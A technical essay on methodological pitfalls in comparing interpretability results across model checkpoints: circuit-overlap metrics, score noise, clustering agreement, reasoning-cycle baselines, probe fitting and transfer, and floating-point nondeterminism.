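These figures come from one model and one task. Mahale has committed to a plan for repeating the study on Pythia-160M but has not run it yet. The grid weights every combination equally, but researchers use some settings much more than others, so 73.2% is not the chance that two real papers would disagree. The surviving circuits are also unevenly distributed across metrics, because the size rule rejected 0.3% of combinations with one metric and 77.9% with another.

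Using identical settings for both checkpoints avoids this problem, but the result may still hold only at those settings, and it's hard to tell whether it does without trying a few others.

### Circuits of different sizes

Suppose one circuit has 200 edges, another has 1,000, and the second contains all of the first. They share 200 of 1,000 distinct edges, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.2 and their displacement is 0.8. A looser cut-off for the larger circuit may be enough to produce this seemingly drastic change. In general, the Jaccard similarity of two circuits can't exceed the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger's.

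This strongly affects Mahale's median of 0.04, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Based on the paper's counts of circuits at each size, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in 47% of all pairs. Those pairs can't have a Jaccard above 0.04 even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one entirely. So the median mostly reflects how much the sizes varied, and is weak evidence of whether the settings disagree on which edges matter most.

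Size also distorted Mahale's comparison with chance, which replaced every circuit with a random set of the same number of edges and converted those sets into statements as well. When circuits of all sizes were pooled, the real ones looked less consistent than the random ones, with statements differing in 0.7316 of pairs against 0.6774. But a random set of 1,000 edges or more touches all 156 components, so it always leads to the same statement, and these large sets lowered the random average. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the real ones were more consistent, with statements differing in 0.2746 of pairs against 0.4230 for random ones.

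Even the equal-size figures are averages over very different cases:

| Edges | Number of circuits | Share of pairs that differ, real | Share of pairs that differ, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.454 | 0.733 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.464 | 0.731 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.512 | 0.637 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.426 | 0.142 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.571 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

Real circuits were more consistent than random ones only up to 200 edges. Beyond that, the random baseline isn't useful because nearly all random circuits lead to the same statement. About 40% of the equal-size pairs come from circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges, whose statements never disagree. Without those pairs, the disagreement rate for real circuits would be about 0.45. The overall rate of 0.2746 is therefore low partly because it includes circuits too large to support a specific statement.

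Smaller studies have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues changed the averaging and ablation methods for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a task about comparing years, and the Jaccard similarity between the resulting circuit and a reference circuit was only 0.086. The circuits had 10 and 28 edges, so the highest possible value was 0.36. They shared only three edges, so seven of the ten in the smaller circuit are missing from the larger one, but 0.086 still makes the disagreement look worse than it is.

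Using the same threshold for both checkpoints can still produce graphs with different numbers of edges. The Qwen3-1.7B study avoids this by cutting every graph off at 10,000 edges.

### Noise in the scores

Méloux and colleagues trace much of the instability to the scores of individual edges. In GPT-2 small, they calculated exact scores for every edge on every prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean, so how much an edge matters depends a lot on the prompt. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

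Averaging should reduce this noise. The error of an average over n prompts is the standard deviation divided by √n, so with 1,000 prompts it would be about 1.6% of the mean for a typical exact score and 3.2% for an EAP score with a standard deviation equal to its mean. That's plenty for recognizing the strongest edges. But a circuit is a yes-or-no selection, and edges close to the cut-off have nearly equal averages, so a small error decides which of them get in. (Small numerical differences between computers can tip the same edges.)

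When Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the whole procedure, the average Jaccard between circuits was 0.561. For circuits of equal size, this means they share about 72% of their edges. The average was 0.790 with newly generated sets of prompts and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. It is odd that resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones. Part of the reason may be that a resample repeats some prompts and omits others, as with the resampled graphs in the section on test inputs, but the paper doesn't test this. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

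Better scoring removes some of the noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at each step between the corrupted and the real prompt, even though an activation may move a lot in one step and barely at all in the next. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moved:

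score = Σₖ gradientₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Here aₖ is the activation at step k. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts, found a circuit from each set, and compared the circuits at a range of sizes. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's in models from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B, and were about as faithful.

The same paper found a source of variation that better scoring can't remove. Circuits built separately for each prompt in GPT-2 small, on a subject-verb agreement task, fell into two groups according to the prompts' templates, with almost no overlap between the groups. The 0.799 for paraphrased prompts is compatible with this result because Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over a whole set of prompts before selecting a circuit, which can hide differences between templates. Two checkpoints' circuits could therefore differ only because the checkpoints were given different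 mixtures of templates.

### Guarantees against changes in the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee that small changes to the data won't change the circuit. Their method randomly deletes each example with probability p, runs any discovery method on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component is "in" if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and "out" if it is absent from more than a share τ. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out of the circuit. With 99.9% confidence, each "in" or "out" decision stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

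r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. The default for image models is p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. The largest value in the paper is 59, and reaching it with τ = 0.95 would take p = 0.99, so each run would see only about 1% of the examples. This only works with a large dataset.

On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit was as accurate as the ordinary EAP-IG circuit but used 12.9% of the model's edges instead of 30%. The method also seems useful for comparing checkpoints, although Anani and colleagues don't use it that way. If an edge is "in" for one checkpoint and "out" for the other, a few changed prompts couldn't have caused the difference. If the edge is "in" for one checkpoint and the method abstains on the other, it hasn't detected a difference. But the guarantee doesn't cover changes to the metric, the ablation method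 or any of the other settings that Mahale varied.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Even when the sizes match and the scores are precise, two checkpoints whose circuits have different edges may compute the answer in the same way. A model often has several routes to the same answer, and a discovery method that looks for a small circuit has to pick one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* shows that a single task can have several structurally distinct circuits that are all faithful, sparse and complete.

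In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the right answer is "D". They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control condition with words from all four. They then used ACDC to extract three circuits per condition from each model, 75 in total.

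In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.366. Circuits from the same band, extracted from new samples of words, averaged 0.385, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. Same-band overlap was reliably higher in every model, but only by 0.013 to 0.032.

The team then tested what the differing edges do by adding the edges found in only one condition to those shared by all five and measuring the gain in accuracy. The gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as on the condition the edges came from. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest, which was bad at the task. So the circuits had different edges but were not specialized to their conditions, or at least not enough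 to be detected in these tests.

As a positive control, the team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token: copy from the prompt or recall an answer from memory. In six of them, switching off groups of components confirmed that the rules used different parts of the model. The same procedure found a Jaccard similarity of 0.789 between repeated circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. The edges specific to one rule had no effect on the other.

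Mahale saw this as the strongest objection to the multiverse study. If the thousands of circuits were all interchangeable, their differences wouldn't matter much. So Mahale checked which prompts each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but some agreement happens by chance, because two unrelated circuits that are usually right will often be right together. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

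κ = (p − p_chance) / (1 − p_chance)

Kappa measures how far observed agreement exceeds chance, and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 59.7% of prompts. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

It is unclear how well this result applies to circuits that work. The smallest circuits, a third of the pool, were right on only about 51% of prompts. If being right means preferring the correct one of two names, they were guessing, and guesses don't agree beyond chance. The largest circuits were right on about 95% of prompts and agreed on 92%. Their kappa was also low, but when circuits rarely fail, kappa depends on a few errors. Mahale changed the settings, while Bayat Makou and colleagues kept them fixed and changed the inputs, which is closer to a well-matched comparison between checkpoints.

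Results from larger models are less reassuring. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several variants of four tasks and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one for 86, and in neither for seven. Those seven pairs are the best evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for what looks like one task. The overlap between circuits barely predicted whether they transferred. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one way and 0.45 for neither.

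They also found that a faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. On a scale where 1 means a circuit fully reproduces the model's behaviour, a circuit for arithmetic scored −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on arithmetic. But a circuit extracted from an even mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task. Nearly all of its edges were also in at least one of the separate circuits. If fine-tuning changes which kinds of prompt a model handles well, a circuit extracted from mixed prompts may change because the mixture of prompts changed.

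High overlap can also be misleading. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us (2026)* found that most of each circuit, at the level of whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, is shared across different tasks. Two checkpoints could therefore have very similar circuits only because both include components that the model uses across tasks.

### Comparing the circuits of two checkpoints

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how an unnoticed choice can create agreement between checkpoints. They trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. One model was ordinary and another had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. For each model, they ranked the attention heads by how many of the circuit's connections pass through them, then compared the ten highest-ranked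 heads. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.666, or about eight shared heads.

However, many heads had exactly the same score, and the software broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, so it tended to pick the same heads for both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the Jaccard similarity fell to 0.028. The same problem can affect any graph with a fixed number of edges, since ties at the cut-off have to be broken somehow.

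Here is a procedure that would catch most of the problems in this section:

1. Fix every setting in the table above for both checkpoints, along with the prompts and a random rule for breaking ties. Publish them.
2. Keep the same number of edges in both circuits. If the sizes have to differ, report the share of the smaller circuit that the larger one contains, next to the Jaccard.
3. Repeat the comparison at several sizes, such as 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 edges, and report the overlap at each. A difference that appears at only one size probably comes from edges near that cut-off. Averaging over sizes can reverse a result, as it did for Mahale.
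4. Calculate the overlap of random circuits at each size. For two random circuits of k edges in a model with E edges, the expected Jaccard is about k / (2E − k), or 0.0031 for 200 edges in GPT-2 small.
5. Extract several circuits from each checkpoint with newly drawn prompts. The overlap between checkpoints should be clearly lower than the overlap within each one before it counts as a difference.
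6. Run each checkpoint with the other's circuit and see how much worse it does than with its own.
7. Repeat the whole comparison with a second metric and a second ablation method.

The random baseline in step 4 is usually easy to beat, so passing it doesn't prove much. But the baseline can be high when there are few things to choose from. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from the same sparse model and compared groups of connections instead of single edges, the overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, while random selections of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77. The overlap between their ordinary and sparse models was 0.163 on the same kind of comparison, against 0.155 for random draws that favoured high-scoring groups.

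Step 6 adapts the transfer test from Rai and colleagues. If f(C, M) is the faithfulness of circuit C in model M, the loss from using checkpoint A's circuit in checkpoint B is

loss = f(C_B, B) − f(C_A, B)

with both circuits at the same size. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed only if the loss exceeded the noise they estimated by resampling the test prompts. The same rule makes sense here. For example, if B's own circuit scores 0.90 and A's scores 0.87 in B, with a noise level of 0.05, the test hasn't found a functional difference, however few edges the circuits share.

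A test of a circuit should keep only the circuit's edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of every component that has at least one edge in the circuit, which lets through a lot of information from outside the circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 0.85, so almost any circuit would seem to transfer.

The test also requires the same edge label to refer to corresponding edges in both models, which is mostly true of a base model and its fine-tuned version. For separately trained models, the researcher first has to match components by what they do. Otherwise, the test would fail even if the mechanisms were identical.

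## Setting up clustering and regression

Clustering and regression fit something new to the activations, such as a set of groups or a linear probe, whereas circuit discovery selects from components the model already has. Two checkpoints can therefore give different results because the fitting went differently, even if their activations carry the same information.

### How k-means groups activations

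*K-means* is the most common clustering algorithm. It starts from k points, called centres, and assigns each activation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it, repeating both steps until the assignments stop changing. The total squared distance from the activations to their centres never rises, but the algorithm can stop while that distance is still well above its minimum, so different starting centres can give different clusters.

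The simplest k-means start uses k randomly chosen activations as the centres. K-means++ spreads the starting centres out by choosing each new one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. Researchers usually try several starts and keep the one with the best fit. Both checkpoints should get the same number of starts, because extra starts can only improve the fit.

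The lowest possible total also falls as k grows, so we can't use a low total to choose k. One option is to choose the k whose clusters recur most consistently on new samples of text. When comparing checkpoints, it is safer to run both at the same several values of k, because choosing a separate k for each would change every statistic that depends on the number of clusters.

K-means relies on distances, so the coordinates that vary most have the most influence. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 30 and 100 others have a standard deviation of 1. The first contributes 900 of the 1,000 units of variance, so k-means will mostly group the activations by that coordinate. Standardizing each coordinate (subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation) prevents this. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) standardized every column of their data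 and then subtracted each row's average, because variation common to all the texts would otherwise have dominated the distances.

Researchers often reduce the number of dimensions before clustering, for example by keeping only the directions with the largest variance (principal component analysis, or PCA). If they compute these directions separately for each checkpoint, the clusterings start from different inputs. Methods that draw two- or three-dimensional maps, such as t-SNE and UMAP, mostly preserve which points are close neighbours and can distort longer distances. Gordon and colleagues use UMAP only to illustrate clusters they found with another method.

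### Measuring whether two clusterings agree

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so a comparison has to look at which texts end up together. The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) does this by counting pairs of texts. Let S be the number of pairs that both clusterings put together, A the number that the first puts together, B the number that the second puts together, and N the number of all pairs. Then

ARI = (S − AB/N) / (½(A + B) − AB/N)

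AB/N is the value of S we'd expect by chance for clusters of these sizes. The index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Suppose one clustering splits six texts into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another splits them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Then S = 4, A = 6, B = 7 and N = 15, so the ARI is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. The two clusterings agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, but much of that agreement would happen by chance.

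*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) compared popular clustering algorithms on public datasets such as flower measurements and gene activity. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) between different algorithms was mostly around 0.5. Even plain k-means and k-means++, which differ only in how they choose their starting centres, reached only 0.812. When the data were clustered after dimension reduction, changing the reduction method also gave ARI values mostly around 0.5.

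So an ARI of 0.8 between a base model's clusters and a fine-tuned model's could come from the starting centres alone. Those datasets were tables of measurements, and activations may behave differently, so the researcher should refit the base model's clusters several times. The check is whether the refits agree clearly less with the fine-tuned model's clusters than with each other. High agreement doesn't make clusters meaningful. On a breast cancer dataset, Gan and colleagues found moderately stable clusters that didn't match the known disease types at all.

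### Which activations to fit the clusters to

Fitting clusters to each checkpoint separately lets them reflect each model's structure. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is suitable for comparing the results because it doesn't depend on how the clusters are numbered. Other statistics are harder to compare. For example, the number of times a model returns to the same cluster depends on how finely the clusters divide its activations, which can differ between checkpoints even when k is the same.

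Fitting one set of clusters to the pooled activations gives each cluster number the same meaning in both checkpoints. However, if fine-tuning shifted all the activations in one direction, k-means may separate the two checkpoints, so that nearly every cluster contains activations from only one. Subtracting each checkpoint's average activation first removes the shift, along with any real change it represents. The checkpoint that supplies more activations also tends to get more clusters. A checkpoint that writes five times as many reasoning steps as the other provides five sixths of the pooled data, so the researcher should draw equal numbers of activations from each.

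The researcher can also fit the clusters to the base model and apply them to the fine-tuned model. This has the same weakness as using one feature dictionary for every checkpoint, because each activation is assigned to its nearest centre even if that centre is far away. If the fine-tuned model's activations lie much further from their centres than the base model's do, the clusters don't describe the fine-tuned model well.

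Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so cluster centres from one can't be used in another, but the list of texts in each cluster can. Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters among 780,000 short pieces of text in Pythia-14M, using vectors that describe how each attention head responds when the training data gives a piece more weight. The same lists remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, as measured by conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's nearest-neighbour links that lead outside the group. This is a good way to avoid refitting, though some of the clusters contain only texts that end in the same token, and those would probably stay coherent in almost any model.

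### Do reasoning models think in circles?

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, used k-means to compare reasoning models with their base models. Their main pair was Qwen2.5-32B and a distilled version of it, which had been trained further to imitate worked solutions from the larger DeepSeek-R1. Both answered maths problems from three sets of increasing difficulty.

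The team treated each line of an answer as one reasoning step. They averaged the activations over the line's tokens, at a layer about 90% of the way through the model, and grouped the averages into 200 clusters. For example, one cluster contained multiplications and another steps that begin with "Wait". The clusters of successive steps form a path, which has a cycle if it leaves a cluster and later returns to it.

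The distilled model's paths contained cycles more often at every layer and on all three problem sets. They returned to their most-revisited cluster about five times per answer. Minegishi and colleagues connect the cycles to the model's tendency to recheck its work, and suggest that the cycles help its performance.

The result might depend on the choice of 200 clusters, so the study also used 50 and 100 on the easiest problem set. Fewer clusters gave more cycles, but the distilled model had more cycles than the base model at every cluster count and layer. However, the study doesn't control for answer length, and reasoning models write longer answers, which have more chances to return to an earlier cluster.

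We can work out how much of this to expect from length alone. If each step lands in one of k clusters at random, the chance of at least one revisit in n steps is

1 − (1 − 1/k)(1 − 2/k) ⋯ (1 − (n − 1)/k)

This is the same calculation as the chance that two people in a room share a birthday.

| Clusters (k) | 10 random steps | 30 random steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
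| 200 | 20% | 90% |

Like the sweep, random steps give more cycles with fewer clusters, and more cycles in longer answers at every k. The table counts immediate repeats. Excluding them, as the team's definition does, changes the bottom row to 17% and 88%. Uneven clusters raise the baseline further. If one cluster contains 10% of the steps and the other 199 share the rest equally, the chance of a revisit in 10 steps rises from 20% to 40%.

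Length may also explain why cycles became more common on harder problems, since harder problems usually take more steps. It is unclear whether the team fitted the clusters to each model separately or to both together, and the two methods could give different cycle counts for the same answers.

Their other measures have a scaling problem. The diameter of a path is the longest of the shortest routes between its clusters, measured by distance between cluster centres, so doubling the size of a checkpoint's activations would double its diameter. Minegishi and colleagues found that diameters grow with depth in the model and read this as broader exploration, but activations also tend to get larger with depth. They also report a small-world index, which compares how tightly the nodes cluster, and how long the routes are, with what a random graph would give. A random graph's expected clustering falls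 as the number of nodes rises, so a longer path that visits more clusters will tend to score higher.

In one of the paper's tests, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct processed two collections of reasoning data without any fine-tuning, and one collection gave graphs with larger diameters and more cycles at every layer. The weights were identical, so the whole difference came from the data.

Dividing by the size of the graph doesn't always remove the effect of length. In *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) build reasoning graphs from written text instead of activations, and divide their measures by the number of steps or possible links. Their exploration density is the number of links divided by n(n − 1), where n is the number of steps. A plain chain of n steps has n − 1 links, so its density is 1/n, which is 0.1 for 10 steps and about 0.03 for 30.

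A better control is to compare answers with the same number of steps, for example by cutting every path off after 20. The researcher can also simulate random paths of the observed lengths, using each cluster as often as the model does, and report only the cycles beyond that baseline. Running both models on the same written solutions would best separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the text. Without any of these controls, the higher number of cycles in the distilled model's answers isn't evidence that it organizes its reasoning differently, because the model could simply be writing more.

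### Fitting a probe

A linear probe predicts a property y from an activation h as w·h + b. Activations often have more coordinates than there are training texts, so many different weights w fit the training data perfectly. *Ridge regression* picks one solution by penalizing large weights. It minimizes

Σ(y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The effect is easiest to see along one principal direction of the activations at a time. If s² is the sum of the squared activations along that direction (after subtracting the average), ridge regression keeps a fraction

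s² / (s² + λ)

of the prediction that unpenalized regression would make. With λ = 10 and s² = 100, this is 100/110, or 0.91.

If every activation in a second checkpoint is half as large, s² is 25 and the fraction drops to 25/35, or 0.71. If this direction predicts the property perfectly, the share of variance that the probe explains falls from 0.99 to 0.92, although the two checkpoints contain the same information. Doubling the number of texts roughly doubles s², which raises the fraction for the first checkpoint to 0.95.

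Standardizing each checkpoint's activations with its own means and standard deviations fixes the scale problem. The researcher should compute these on the training texts only, so that information about the held-out texts doesn't leak into the fit. Choosing λ separately for each checkpoint from the same list of values is also fairer than using the same λ for both.

Standardizing causes a different problem when the probe's direction itself is needed, perhaps to remove it from the model. Converting the weights back to the original coordinates divides each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation, which favours coordinates that barely vary. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compared probe directions with random ones. Most probe directions carried tens of times as much of the activations' variation as a random direction did, but in one pretrained model with the Mamba architecture (an alternative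 to the transformer), the probe direction carried no more than a random one. Removing it had almost no effect, but that is not evidence about whether the model uses the property.

**Layer choice.** Papers often report the layer where a probe works best, but several layers can tie, which makes the choice arbitrary. On a task that tracks how deeply brackets are nested, every small model that Jiang trained reached an accuracy of 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers. For the four-layer Mamba model, the best layer was the third for some seeds and the fourth for others. Removing the probe's direction reduced above-chance accuracy by 12% to 14% at one layer and not at all at the other, so averaging over seeds made the model look erratic. Jiang takes the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the best. In a comparison of two checkpoints, such a tie could easily be mistaken for a feature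 moving to another layer.

**Folds.** In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the texts into five parts, fits the probe on four, tests it on the fifth and rotates. All the tokens from one text belong in the same part, for the same reason that it is better to resample whole texts. Both checkpoints should get the same split. A rare label may be missing from a test split. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes to detect unsafe answers. On one dataset, only about 1% of one model's answers were unsafe, and one of the three test splits contained none, so it had no score. The labels came from each model's own answers, so their balance also differed between models, from 2% to 12% unsafe in the main group.

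**Convergence.** Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no properties, has no formula for the best weights, so the software improves them step by step until they converge or it reaches an iteration limit. Activations on very different scales slow this down, so one checkpoint's probe may converge while the other's stops early. If the two classes separate perfectly and there is no penalty on large weights, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, and the result depends on when the software stopped. The researcher should check every fit for convergence warnings.

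### Refitting a probe or transferring it

A researcher with a probe for the base model can fit a new one to the fine-tuned model or apply the old one unchanged. Refitting tests whether the information is linearly readable in the new checkpoint. Transferring tests whether the old rule for reading it still works. The answers can differ:

| | The old probe still works | The old probe fails |
|---|---|---|
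| **A new probe works** | Both checkpoints encode the property in a similar way | The information is there, but in a different form or on a different scale |
| **A new probe fails** | The new fit probably had too little data or didn't converge | The information may be gone, or both probes may be too weak to find it |

Bakker and Louizos give a clear example of the top right cell. Their probes used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether a model would get a maths problem right. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (50% is guessing). On GPT-OSS-20B, probes transferred from other models scored 52.4%, while a probe fitted to GPT-OSS-20B scored 78.7%. Someone who had tried only the transferred probes might have concluded that this model doesn't represent whether its solution is on track.

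Those probes could run on several models because Bakker and Louizos described each activation by its angles to the activations of 300 fixed texts, called anchors. The 17th number is then the angle to text 17 in every model. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, so a probe trained on raw activations from one will run on the other without an error. But it scored 48.0% on average on multiple-choice questions, no better than guessing. With the anchors, the average was 94.0%.

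Normalization alone can make a transfer fail. A probe standardizes its inputs with the means and standard deviations of its training data, and these may put another model's activations on the wrong scale. Bakker and Louizos tested this with a small nonlinear probe that detects unsafe answers. With the original model's statistics, it scored 57.7% on one dataset and 62.9% on another. Recomputing the statistics from the new model's anchor texts, without changing the probe's weights, raised the scores to 76.5% and 78.0%.

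Linear probes were much less sensitive, with scores changing by about one point at most in a check with one seed. AUROC probably hides part of the problem, because it depends only on how the probe ranks examples. If every activation shifts by the same amount, a linear probe's outputs all shift equally and the ranking stays the same, but a fixed alarm threshold may then flag everything or nothing. Accuracy at the old threshold is therefore worth reporting alongside AUROC.

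Transfer also depends on its direction. On general-knowledge questions, a probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 94.8% on a 70-billion-parameter version, close to the 96.0% scored by the larger model's own probe. The larger model's probe scored 50.5% on the smaller model, but even the smaller model's own probe reached only 68.2%, so there was less for a probe to detect. Across Bakker and Louizos's multiple-choice tests, probes transferred worse to models that answered fewer questions correctly. A failed transfer may therefore reflect how good the second model is at the task more than where it stores the answer.

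Parent models and their descendants share coordinates, so transferring a raw probe between them is reasonable, but the probe can still lose accuracy quickly. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to recognize unsafe requests in Qwen2.5-3B, then fine-tuned the model on 256 or 512 examples to refuse them. The old probes lost 8 to 10 points. They also lost 2 to 4 points when the original weights were stored at lower precision, without any further training.

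*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compares probes refitted on Qwen3-0.6B and on a public version of it trained with GRPO. The probes, which distinguish reasoning problems from factual questions, had an AUROC of 1.00 in both models, but their directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45. Nabi concludes that GRPO preserved the information and changed where it is. I would read the cosine more cautiously, because many directions can separate two classes that are this easy to tell apart. Even within the base model, the directions found by two methods had an average cosine similarity of only 0.85, and less in the middle layers. Fitting the probe separately on two halves of the base model's data would show how much of the gap between 0.45 and 1 is noise.

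### Refitting after removing a direction

To test whether a model uses a property that a probe detects, researchers often remove the probe's direction from the activations. They conclude that the model relied on the property if it then does worse, and that it didn't if nothing changes. Both conclusions assume that the removal deleted the information. Jiang tested this assumption by fitting a new probe to the altered activations. The new probe recovered almost exactly the original accuracy, for example 0.988 after the removal against 0.987 before it. In 58 of 60 runs, the accuracy after removing one direction was within 0.02 of the original.

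For example, suppose a model stores the same yes-or-no value in two coordinates, and the probe reads the first. Removing that coordinate disables the old probe, but the value remains in the second coordinate, where a new probe can read it. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first coordinate and stays the same if it uses the second.

Jiang instead removes a direction, refits the probe, removes the new direction, and continues until no linear probe beats chance or the budget runs out. Jiang then compares the damage from removing all of these directions with the damage from removing equally many random ones. On two simple tasks, removing one direction eliminated at most 4.9% of the models' above-chance accuracy. Removing the full set eliminated 78% to 98% of it in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated at most 3.9%.

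This matters for comparing checkpoints because fine-tuning may spread a property over more directions. Removing one direction would then do less damage to the fine-tuned model, and a researcher could wrongly report that it relies on the property less. Both checkpoints should lose the same number of directions, and not so many that random removal does serious damage too. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions out of 128 cost the transformer 59% of its above-chance accuracy. With 32 directions, the probe's set cost 83% and a random set cost 4%. (Jiang ran this repeated removal only on small four-layer models and on two pretrained ones with 130 and 160 million parameters, and a nonlinear trace of the property could survive it.)

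### Controls for probes

Shuffling the labels and refitting shows what score the procedure gets when there is nothing to find. Nabi's probe fell from an AUROC of 1.00 to 0.48 with random labels. Replacing the activations with random vectors of the same width is a similar check. It is most useful when the checkpoints have different widths, because a probe with more inputs can overfit more easily.

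Neither control catches a probe that relies on something trivial about the text. Nabi first compared maths problems with short factual questions, and prompt length alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.994. After the lengths were approximately matched, length scored 0.66, but a classifier that used only word frequencies still scored 0.99, so the activations could show almost nothing beyond vocabulary. If both checkpoints get the same texts, a text-only baseline scores the same for both and can't create a difference between them. But an easy task can hide a difference, because when both probes score 1.00, the comparison can't detect a change in either direction.

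An untrained checkpoint, with the same architecture and random weights, is a stricter baseline than text statistics. Its activations still depend on the tokens in the text and their positions, so a probe may do quite well on them. Only improvement over that score is evidence of something the model learned. The researcher should standardize these activations too, because their scale can be very different from a trained model's.

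Differences in ability can also look like differences in representation. Jiang trained some models to predict what kind of bracket was open and others to predict only how many were open. A probe could recover the kind of bracket only from the first group. In a larger pretrained model, that difference disappeared when Jiang compared the two versions at the same task accuracy.

The last control is nested selection, which means choosing the layer and penalty on data that isn't used for the reported score. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 0.70 at every layer and the test set has 200 texts. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 0.032. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best of 28 layers would score about 0.77 on average, and the best of 12 about 0.75. Real layers have correlated errors, so the inflation is smaller, but it still favours the deeper model.

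To avoid it, the researcher sets aside one fold for testing, chooses the layer and penalty by cross-validation within the remaining folds, scores the chosen probe once on the test fold, and repeats this for every fold. Bakker and Louizos, who did not take the shortcut, found that choosing the depth on the test data often gave a better score than choosing it on validation data, but only the second score estimates how a probe would do on new texts.

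## Measuring numerical instability

Circuits, clusters and probes are all computed from activations, and two computers running the same weights on the same texts can produce activations that differ in the last few digits. Many interpretability results are selections, such as the 50 strongest features or the 10,000 heaviest edges. A tiny difference can change which items are selected, even though it would hardly affect an average over thousands of tokens.

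### Why identical inputs give different numbers

Computers store most of these numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so a total can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the exact total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. An example in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* sums four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, although the exact total is zero.

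Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant decimal digits. FP32 takes twice the memory and has about seven. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders and gets different sums in BF16 but the same sum in FP32.

Each entry in a matrix product can be a sum of thousands of terms. A GPU splits the sum into pieces, adds up each piece and combines the results, so the order of addition depends on the split. The program that does this is a *kernel*. Software libraries have many kernels for the same operation and pick one based on the GPU type and the shapes of the matrices. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same search for the fastest kernel settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The search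 picked the same settings on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. The GPUs also contain tensor cores, circuits for multiplying matrices, whose rounding is undocumented and varies between generations.

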